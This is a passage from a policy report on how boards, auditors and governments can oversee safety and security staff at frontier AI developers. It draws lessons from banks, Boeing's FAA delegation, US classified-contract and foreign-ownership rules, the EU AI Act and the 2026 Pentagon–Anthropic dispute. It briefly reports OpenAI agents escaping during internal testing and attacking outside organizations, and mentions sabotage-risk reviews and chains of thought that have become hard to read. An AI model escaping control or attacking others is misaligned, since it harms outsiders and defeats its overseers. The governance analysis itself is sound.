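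The researchers found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk near the thresholds. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk. Risk fell at banks after the law passed, but the new committees and officers did not explain the fall. The law also required risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's committee. The researchers could not establish whether officers did this, so the study tests only the effect of appointing them, not the effect of the reporting line.

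The three results can all be true. A bank that chooses to give its risk officer high rank and access to the board probably wants someone to restrain it, while a bank that appoints one because the law requires it can give the officer little authority beyond the title. The White House Accord calls for its signatories to have a board committee, but the evidence from banks gives little reason to expect that having a committee will by itself change what executives do.

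### Boeing's employees who work for the regulator

Before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets its safety rules. For a large jet, this requires thousands of judgments about tests, drawings and calculations, far more than the FAA's engineers can make. Congress has therefore long allowed the agency to delegate some of the work to people outside government, including the manufacturer's staff.

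Aircraft certification at Boeing is the closest tested case of a government directing a safety unit inside a company. Boeing and the FAA first agree on certification plans, which list the rules that apply to each part of the aircraft and how Boeing will show that it meets them. Boeing's engineers then run the tests and write the reports. The FAA can decide for itself whether each report shows compliance, or delegate that decision to a unit of Boeing employees who sign on the government's behalf.

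Until 2009, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers to do this work, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under the system that replaced this, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing managed a unit whose members it chose, and the FAA mainly supervised the unit as a whole. By the time of the crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing certification work under the supervision of an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

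The FAA handed Boeing more of the certification decisions as development of the 737 MAX went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation normally grows as a project matures and the regulator becomes more comfortable with a design, so the increase alone doesn't show that the FAA was careless. But delegating so much left the agency dependent on what Boeing's employees chose to pass on.

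Investigators traced the crashes in 2018 and 2019 partly to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to a September 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In 2013, one of them also agreed with a plan to avoid describing MCAS to people outside the company as a new function, a description that might have led to closer certification work and more pilot training.

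These employees may not have thought they were hiding anything. They had worked at Boeing for years, believed in the aircraft, and may have seen the simulator result as an ordinary problem that pilots could handle. But they also had reason to fear their managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international group of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure in a review commissioned by the FAA.

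The FAA had failures of its own. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but that key certification engineers did not. The House report also described disputes over other safety features in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. A unit member considering a complaint to the FAA could reasonably have doubted that the agency would support her against the company.

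### What changed after the crashes

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve new members of units like Boeing's, and it assigns advisers to work with them. A company may not stop its unit members from talking directly to the agency, and supervisors who interfere with the members' work can face civil penalties. In terms of the principal-agent test, Congress tried to make the government more likely to learn of interference and to add a penalty for the people responsible.

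In 2021, FAA officials interviewed 32 of the unit's about 1,400 members, and 35 percent, or about 11 people, still raised concerns about pressure or their independence. The sample was small and the questions differed from those in Boeing's 2016 survey, so the two percentages don't show whether conditions had improved. The interviews also took place before the FAA had begun approving new members, so they are a poor test of the law.

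An expert panel required by the 2020 law provided a better test. It spent about a year on its review, conducted more than 250 interviews at several companies, and reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit's management had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and who would be furloughed first. Some employees doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce over safety culture.

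The 2020 law therefore appears to have helped somewhat, although Boeing had its own reasons to reform after two crashes and nobody can separate the effects. The basic conflict remained, since the FAA could protect a unit member's right to refuse to sign but Boeing still decided her raises. The safety staff who brief OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are in a similar position.

The FAA's penalties for companies that pressure employees have been small. In August 2020, it proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over alleged problems at its South Carolina factory, including undue pressure on unit members. Boeing's revenue that year was about $58 billion. The agency has had much more influence when it withheld something Boeing needed. In 2019, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it didn't return any of that authority until September 2025. After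 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month for well over a year. Those measures cost Boeing sales, so executives had a strong reason to satisfy the agency.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Internal auditors answer to the board, which is meant to free them from the pressure that Boeing's unit members faced. Under Schuett's proposal for AI developers, the chief risk officer would tell the directors how dangerous a model is, and the chief auditor would tell them how much to trust that judgment. The auditor might report, for example, that the safety unit's tests were sound but covered too few of the ways people would use the model.

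Schuett describes several jobs auditors could do. They could examine how the safety unit chooses its tests, and sit in on meetings where staff interpret the results. They could hire outside hackers to test the company's security. They could also interview staff to learn whether the company follows its safety framework or merely completes the paperwork, which is tempting when an honest answer could delay a valuable product. Employees could take concerns to the auditors, who would pass them to the board without sending confidential information outside the company.

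The last job would help with the leak inquiries described earlier. Auditors could review a sample of the security unit's cases each year and compare how it treated safety staff with how it treated everyone else. Directors would then learn about any pattern of selective enforcement without supervising every case.

Executives can informally influence auditors, even those who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and Schuett found no established method for auditing an AI developer's safety work. He also expects audits to delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have added weeks or months. He considers the delay worthwhile for society and possibly for the company, but a chief executive competing with another company may disagree.

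*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the practical choices. It proposes dividing the work into three kinds of audit, which differ in cost and in how long their findings stay useful.

| Subject of the audit | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
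| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves | Quickly | High | High |
| The systems around it | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether warnings and launch decisions reach the right people | Slowly | Low | Low |

Gomez and colleagues warn companies against buying only a governance review, which is the cheapest kind of audit because it relies mostly on interviews and documents. They cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had left known software flaws unpatched. An auditor who read only the policies would have missed those flaws.

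They make a similar point about the 737 MAX, where written procedures existed but employees did not consistently follow them. Part of their evidence is the FAA's account of the 2024 Alaska Airlines accident. Nobody died in that accident, so it supports their point about procedures better than their claim that these lapses contributed to fatal accidents.

Audits are harder to time for an AI developer than for most companies. Auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major AI models. An annual audit could describe tests that the company had since replaced several times. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the time between models. The proposal recommends annual reviews as a baseline, extra reviews after incidents, and automated checks of systems such as access logs. More frequent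 audits would take safety staff away from their work.

### The risk to secrets

Auditors need to see sensitive material to do this job, and each additional person with access might leak it or have their account taken over by an intruder. Sharing organization charts and board minutes carries little risk. Descriptions of security controls could help an attacker bypass those controls. Model weights and system logs are the most dangerous to share, but without such technical evidence, auditors can't properly check the model and can say much less about the systems that protect it.

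Gomez and colleagues rate hiring an outside firm to do all the auditing as the greatest risk to information security, though it would look independent. Employees could work within the company's existing protections, but outsiders might say that the company was checking its own work. The proposal recommends combining the two, with a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each of them sees. The specialists might work in a secure room, or have access for a limited time while the company monitored what they opened. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let the research group Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models.

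Outsiders can also conclude less when their access is restricted. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This kind of review can expose weak arguments but is less likely to reveal a false answer.

The board would also have to settle disputes over auditors' access to files. The security unit would normally decide who may open the most sensitive files, even when auditors need them to inspect the unit itself. It could refuse access for a good reason or to hide a failure, and the auditors might not be able to tell which. A director should decide such disputes, with the auditor and the security chief both present. If the director sided with the security chief, the auditor should tell the board which conclusions she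 could no longer support.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers could compare hundreds of banks because a crisis tested them all at once and their losses showed up in public data on share prices and bad loans. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the harms that most worry their safety staff are rare or have not happened. A developer could go years without a disaster because its safety unit was excellent or because it was lucky, and its share price would look much the same in either case.

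The harm also falls on different people. Aebi and colleagues measured shareholders' losses, but a stolen or misused AI model could mostly harm people who own no shares in the company. A board might rationally accept that risk on its shareholders' behalf. An independent risk unit would make the directors better informed without giving them a reason to put the public first.

Aircraft makers also have more settled standards. FAA engineers can test a design against published rules that reflect decades of accidents, and an aircraft changes little between its approval and its first commercial flight. AI safety staff still disagree about which tests are informative, and a company can change a model after testing it. An auditor can check whether the staff ran the tests they promised, but has less basis for saying those tests were enough.

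Boeing's unit members also had the backing of a regulator with legal powers, though it often used those powers poorly. FAA inspectors can enter a factory and demand records, and Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without a certificate. The White House Accord requires no such certificate. If an executive at an AI developer told a tester to soften a report, the tester could complain to the board or, in some cases, to a state attorney general. But the company could launch the model without approval from either, unless its own rules required the board's consent.

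## Which laws let a government reach inside a developer?

The Federal Aviation Administration could direct a unit inside Boeing because Boeing needed the agency's certificates. A government gains similar leverage over an AI developer when the developer wants classified contracts or a foreign investor wants a large stake in it. In the United States, the most detailed rules about security staff apply in those two situations, including rules on who may do the job and who may replace them. Laws written for AI developers cover more of the companies' activities but mostly let them choose their own people and methods.

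### Companies that hold classified information

A US company that handles classified information must follow a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). Five agencies enforce it, including the Departments of Defense and Energy.

eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires every such company to fill three jobs. A senior management official is accountable for security and cannot delegate that accountability. That executive appoints a facility security officer, who directs the protection of classified information, and an insider-threat official, who runs a program to gather and report signs that an employee may be a danger. One person may hold more than one of these jobs. Each official needs a security clearance, so the government can block an appointment by refusing the clearance.

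If an agency suspects that a cleared engineer is passing secrets abroad, its investigators can question her colleagues in private, on company premises and during working hours. The company has to hand over her personnel file and any security or computer records about her. If the agency suspends her clearance, the company must immediately cut off her access to classified material, even if the chief executive doubts the evidence. The agency also inspects the company periodically, occasionally without notice. Once a year, the senior management official must certify in writing that the company has inspected itself and corrected any problems it found.

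A company that breaks these rules can lose its classified work. The agency can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, the agency can revoke the clearance. A company that finds a rule impractical may propose an alternative, but it has to keep following the rule until the agency approves the alternative. It can also complain to the agency or to the office at the National Archives that oversees the program.

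Losing classified work could ruin a defense contractor, but an AI developer that sells mainly to businesses and consumers might easily survive it. The regulation also covers only classified information. An agency could decide who enters the room where engineers adapt a model for the Pentagon, but have no say over how the company guards the same model weights elsewhere. The procedures also don't specify how a safety unit should test a model.

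The insider-threat program also adds to the risk of misuse, because it gives the company an official reason to collect information about its own staff. Federal hotlines let employees report security problems without going through their managers, but they would do little for a researcher with a complaint about an unsafe model.

### Foreign owners and the Government Security Committee

A contractor with a foreign investor may have to change its board as well. The regulation applies when the investor has enough influence over management to put classified information or classified work at risk. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, reports that officials treat 5 percent of the shares or 10 percent of the votes as important thresholds, though neither is decisive. The company's obligations depend on how much power the investor holds.

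| Investor's position | Usual arrangement | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot elect a director | Board resolution | Directors formally shut the investor out of classified information |
| Can have a director, but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | At least one government-approved outside director joins |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps some seats but not a majority |
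| Controls the company and gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Government-approved US citizens vote the shares and sit on the board |

Every arrangement except the board resolution requires a Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the company's board. Its members are the government-approved directors and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. They must ensure that the company promptly investigates security violations and reports them to the authorities. According to the eCFR, the facility security officer is the committee's main adviser and works under its authority. Management chooses the officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and any replacement.

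Under a Government Security Committee, a security officer who found that the investor's staff had been reading files on a shared server could take the matter to the committee, even if the chief executive wanted to treat it as a technical fault. He couldn't replace her without the chair's consent. By the principal-agent test, this raises both the chance that someone notices a violation and the chance that someone acts on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no comparable say over who runs the company's security unit.

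The government-approved directors answer partly to shareholders and partly to the government. Shareholders nominate them, but the Pentagon agency that runs the program must approve each one, and candidates can have no earlier ties to the company. Shareholders generally can't remove one of these directors unless the agency approves both the removal and a successor. A former senior official told Verstein that he or she knew of no removal in five years, and thought that never coming to meetings might be a good enough reason for one.

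Accounts of the directors' legal duties differ. Verstein quotes the agency's template agreement, which is written to override state-law duties to shareholders and lets directors fulfill them only "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest". Under *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, DCSA's own summary, directors should act in the company's best interests, consistent with national security. The difference would matter if a measure improved security slightly at enormous cost. A director might have to support it under the template but could weigh the cost under the summary.

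Firm tenure protects a bad director as much as one who stands up to the owner. Brower and Capito (2025) warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a director whom the owners try to remove may complain to the government about improper control, which gives owners another reason to keep a bad one. The directors are also part-time. DCSA expects them at quarterly meetings, so between meetings they depend heavily on the security officer.

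About 400 companies had such directors in 2015, including the US operations of BAE and Rolls-Royce. Verstein judged the security results mixed and the costs high. One director told him that a $2 billion firm had spent $30 million to keep a single unclassified contract from undermining its classified ones. His conclusions are tentative because the government refused to release even a list of the companies, and he had to rely on archives, interviews and information requests.

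He also describes an older failure that could easily recur at an AI developer. During the Second World War, the US government took over General Dyestuff, a chemical company with German ties, and removed a manager named Ernst Halbach, whom officials considered a front for the enemy. His replacements didn't understand the business, and the company struggled. The government rehired Halbach as a consultant, and he was soon running the company again and earning more than its chief executive. Most government-approved directors today come from the military or intelligence agencies, and on an AI developer's board they too might have to rely on the managers they were supposed to watch.

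A company can appeal a finding of foreign control within the agency, though Verstein doubts that contractors often fight their own customers. The larger limit for AI is that these committees exist to restrain foreign owners. A developer with a few passive foreign shareholders would probably need only a board resolution, and one controlled by an American founder might need nothing. Verstein raises the possibility of extending the system to domestic military contractors, but he thinks its cost often makes it a poor choice.

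### Agreements after a foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can impose similar terms on companies that do no classified work. It reviews foreign investments for risks to national security and can demand a security agreement as a condition of letting a deal proceed. When the company already has an arrangement like those above, the committee often copies it, according to Verstein.

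T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder was the German company Deutsche Telekom, signed an agreement of this kind in 2018, when it planned to merge with Sprint. The committee later fined T-Mobile $60 million after finding that in 2020 and 2021 it had failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and had been slow to report some of the incidents. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger and said the data, which came from a small number of law-enforcement requests, had stayed within the law-enforcement community.

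The case shows that the government can punish a company because its security staff reported a problem late. But the fine was less than a tenth of one percent of T-Mobile's yearly revenue, so the bigger threat is that the committee will recommend blocking or unwinding a deal. Courts can't review the president's decision to do either, but a federal appeals court held in 2014 that a company must see the unclassified evidence against it and have a chance to respond.

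An agreement can cover any of the committee's concerns, so one with an AI developer could in principle specify who may access the model weights. It would bind only a developer that had sold a stake to a foreign investor, so the government could not use this route with a company funded entirely at home.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four duties that Article 55 creates for the most advanced models: testing the models, assessing and reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the models against digital and physical attack. These duties create work for both safety and security units, although the Act places the duties on the company as a whole.

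A Code of Practice finished in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. CSET says signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

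The chapter describes in some detail how a company's leaders should divide responsibility for risk. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a large developer can presume that it has met this commitment if it does four things:

- It assigns oversight to a committee of the board or to another suitable independent body.
- It makes the executives who run research and products responsible for the risks those activities create.
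- It has a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, support and monitor risk management.
- It has a chief auditor or similar person, backed by internal audit, tell the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

This structure closely follows the three lines model. Adopting all of it would change a good deal at OpenAI, whose own framework scored zero on two of the structure's parts. The presumption makes this structure legally safe, but the Code also lets a signatory divide these responsibilities in another way that suits its organization.

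The chapter also asks boards and executives to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A director could cite that clause to ask how much computing power the safety unit received for its last round of tests. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies must also test the integrity of their personnel to check their defenses against insiders, and have a security team respond to alerts about suspicious activity.

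Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They have two days if their model contributed to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so the deadline depends on how quickly its security unit works out what happened. OpenAI learned on July 20, 2026, that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach, so under the Code's timetable an initial report would have been due by July 25.

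Two other clauses bear directly on disputes inside OpenAI. A developer must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale, and the Code lists a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read as an example of relevant information. The leak inquiry at OpenAI began with a news article making a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. Under the Code, companies must also keep track of key decisions about risk and be ready to show them to the AI Office. If that covers decisions during testing, officials could ask why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27.

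### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

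The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the Office asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor them after release. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

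The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organizations, but the Office had found the documents insufficient. These requests come before any formal finding, and coverage through early December mentions no fine against either company.

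*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks. The Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, but OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. However, the Code calls for incident reports from a model's entire lifecycle, which favors a broader reading. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act might not cover internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's controls failed.

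On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the Act's harshest remedy and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents. A recall would cost a developer its European sales, much as the grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing sales. But it would also take a tool away from European businesses, so an executive might doubt that the Commission would order one.

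A fine is a more credible threat. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself. These would make it less dependent on the results that a developer's safety staff choose to send, but officials would still need the company to provide the right version of the model.

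### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, though it also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The company also sends the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which helps with dangers that arise before launch.

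The company writes the framework that the state can enforce. A developer that promised to test every model for hacking skill and then skipped a test could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. It could also weaken the promise beforehand, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, and the company can contest it in court.

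SB 53's incident reports cover less than the EU Code's. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. A security unit that discovered a foreign state copying the weights might have to report it to the EU within five days but not, under that clause, to California.

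New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has added an audit requirement. A state could use an audit to check whether a company's description of its safety unit is accurate, which it can't do from a published framework alone.

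None of these laws lets a state official choose the head of a safety unit or set its budget. The laws can still change what the unit does, because a manager who must describe a test in public has a reason to run it properly. The agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives the state more influence over the company's board, but it rests on the state's power over charities and doesn't extend to other developers.

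### China's controls inside companies

Chinese law gives the state a more direct claim on a company's security staff. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, companies are mainly responsible for guarding against espionage on their own premises, and they must train and organize employees to do it. The security authorities can designate some organizations as key units, which must then name the department and staff responsible. Rules issued by the Ministry of State Security in 2021 also require key units to brief employees before trips abroad and interview them when they return.

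If a company neglects these duties, the authorities can order it to correct the problem, summon its managers, and in more serious cases issue warnings or seek discipline against those responsible. On paper, the company can ask for an administrative review of a penalty and then sue. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also gives organizations and citizens a general duty to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese officials have repeatedly denied asking companies to gather data abroad in violation of local laws.

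The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party branch wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide what the branch needs for its activities. In state-owned companies, the Party organization discusses and decides major matters. In private companies, its formal role is to promote Party policy and to guide and oversee compliance with the law, which does not include command over a security unit. A branch secretary who is also a senior executive could have much more influence than that formal role suggests.

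In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Such an instruction applies to individual employees, and a company's own security staff would be well placed to enforce it. Outsiders can read the statutes but rarely see the instructions, so they can't tell how often officials intervene at a particular Chinese developer. The laws concern secrecy and loyalty, so they seem to do little to help the state judge whether a safety unit has tested a model well.

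### How far each route goes

Governments have much stronger legal tools for directing security staff than for directing safety staff.

| Route | Hold over the security unit | Hold over the safety unit | Main threat to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classified contracts | Required officers and inspections, for classified work | None | Loss of classified work |
| US foreign-ownership arrangements | A board committee with a say over the security officer | None | Loss of classified work |
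| US foreign-investment agreements | Whatever the agreement specifies | Possible, but not their usual purpose | A fine or a blocked deal |
| EU AI Act | Security standards and incident reports | Testing duties and model reports | A fine, restriction or recall |
| US state laws | Mostly disclosure | Mostly disclosure and self-written rules | A fine |
| Chinese security law | Direct instructions from the authorities | Little visible | Orders to the company and discipline for managers |

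Part of the reason is that governments have long experience guarding secrets and know what they want from a security officer, but they have far less experience testing AI models. Disclosure is a sensible start when nobody can yet write a good order. It also suits governments that worry about giving officials too much control over what safety staff find.

The EU's requests are the power most clearly documented in public as having been used on leading developers' security and safety practices. US agencies can apply the contractor rules to any developer that takes classified work, but their inspections are seldom public. Under these rules, no federal official would have a say in who runs the security unit of a US developer that avoided classified contracts and large foreign investors.

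## What happened when the US government intervened in 2026?

The Trump administration intervened three times in 2026 over how leading developers sold or released their models. It excluded Anthropic from military work under procurement law, restricted two of the company's newest models under export-control law, and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. Congress did not write the procurement or export-control laws with AI safety in mind. Officials therefore had strong powers to block a product but few written standards for judging the safety work behind it.

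### The dispute over military use

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon agency that clears contractors vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

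Anthropic's contract terms let the military use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, among other things. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so its safety staff were relying on the military to comply. Claude Gov, the version built for national security work, scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring software can't block anything.

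In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

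Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The supporting paperwork came only afterwards, with a four-page risk memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated March 2 and a formal determination that Hegseth signed on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

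### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials should decide how the military fights. These officials and the laws they pass already limit weapons and surveillance, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from people voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong supports Hegseth, since a contractor has a weaker claim than a general to overrule an elected government.

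Michael's memo also raised a practical worry that nobody can inspect a model and know everything it will do, so the military would be running a "black box" made by a company it no longer trusted. He wrote that Anthropic could hide biases in Claude, or disable or alter it in the middle of an operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, the complaint is serious, because a commander under attack has no time to phone a supplier. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when talking to a software vendor.

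Michael gave a simpler version on CNBC on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons. This explains why the Pentagon wasn't satisfied with canceling its own contract. If an arms maker builds a missile's software with a tool whose owner forbids that use, the military has the same problem even though it never bought the tool. But the terms Michael described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

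Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its tool, because commanders then can't be certain the tool will work when they need it.

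### Anthropic's reply

Amodei told Michael that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about Claude. He said the model wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so restricting use to what was "lawful" protected Americans less than it seemed to. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

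Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with an operation. Once the military installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version replaces it only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested the new version. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how the military used Claude in the operation that Michael mentioned.

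The government later dropped its claim about remote interference and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. Testing reduces that risk but can't eliminate it, because nobody can try every possible prompt. But the government conceded that Claude posed no more of this risk than any other developer's model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on distrust of the company, and it cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason for that distrust.

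### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures, March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation, April 8 |
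| Final ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| View of the company's motive | The law targets sabotage by an adversary | No bad motive needed |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a military system. She reasoned that officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, continued to negotiate a contract, or discussed using Mythos, a later Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, for sensitive work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may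 choose its own suppliers, but the statute gave Hegseth no power to make every defense contractor cut ties with Anthropic.

The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April, it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the second statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

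The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and could in theory supply an altered update. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Lin had examined similar refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

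Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she was applying a different statute, so both results can stand.

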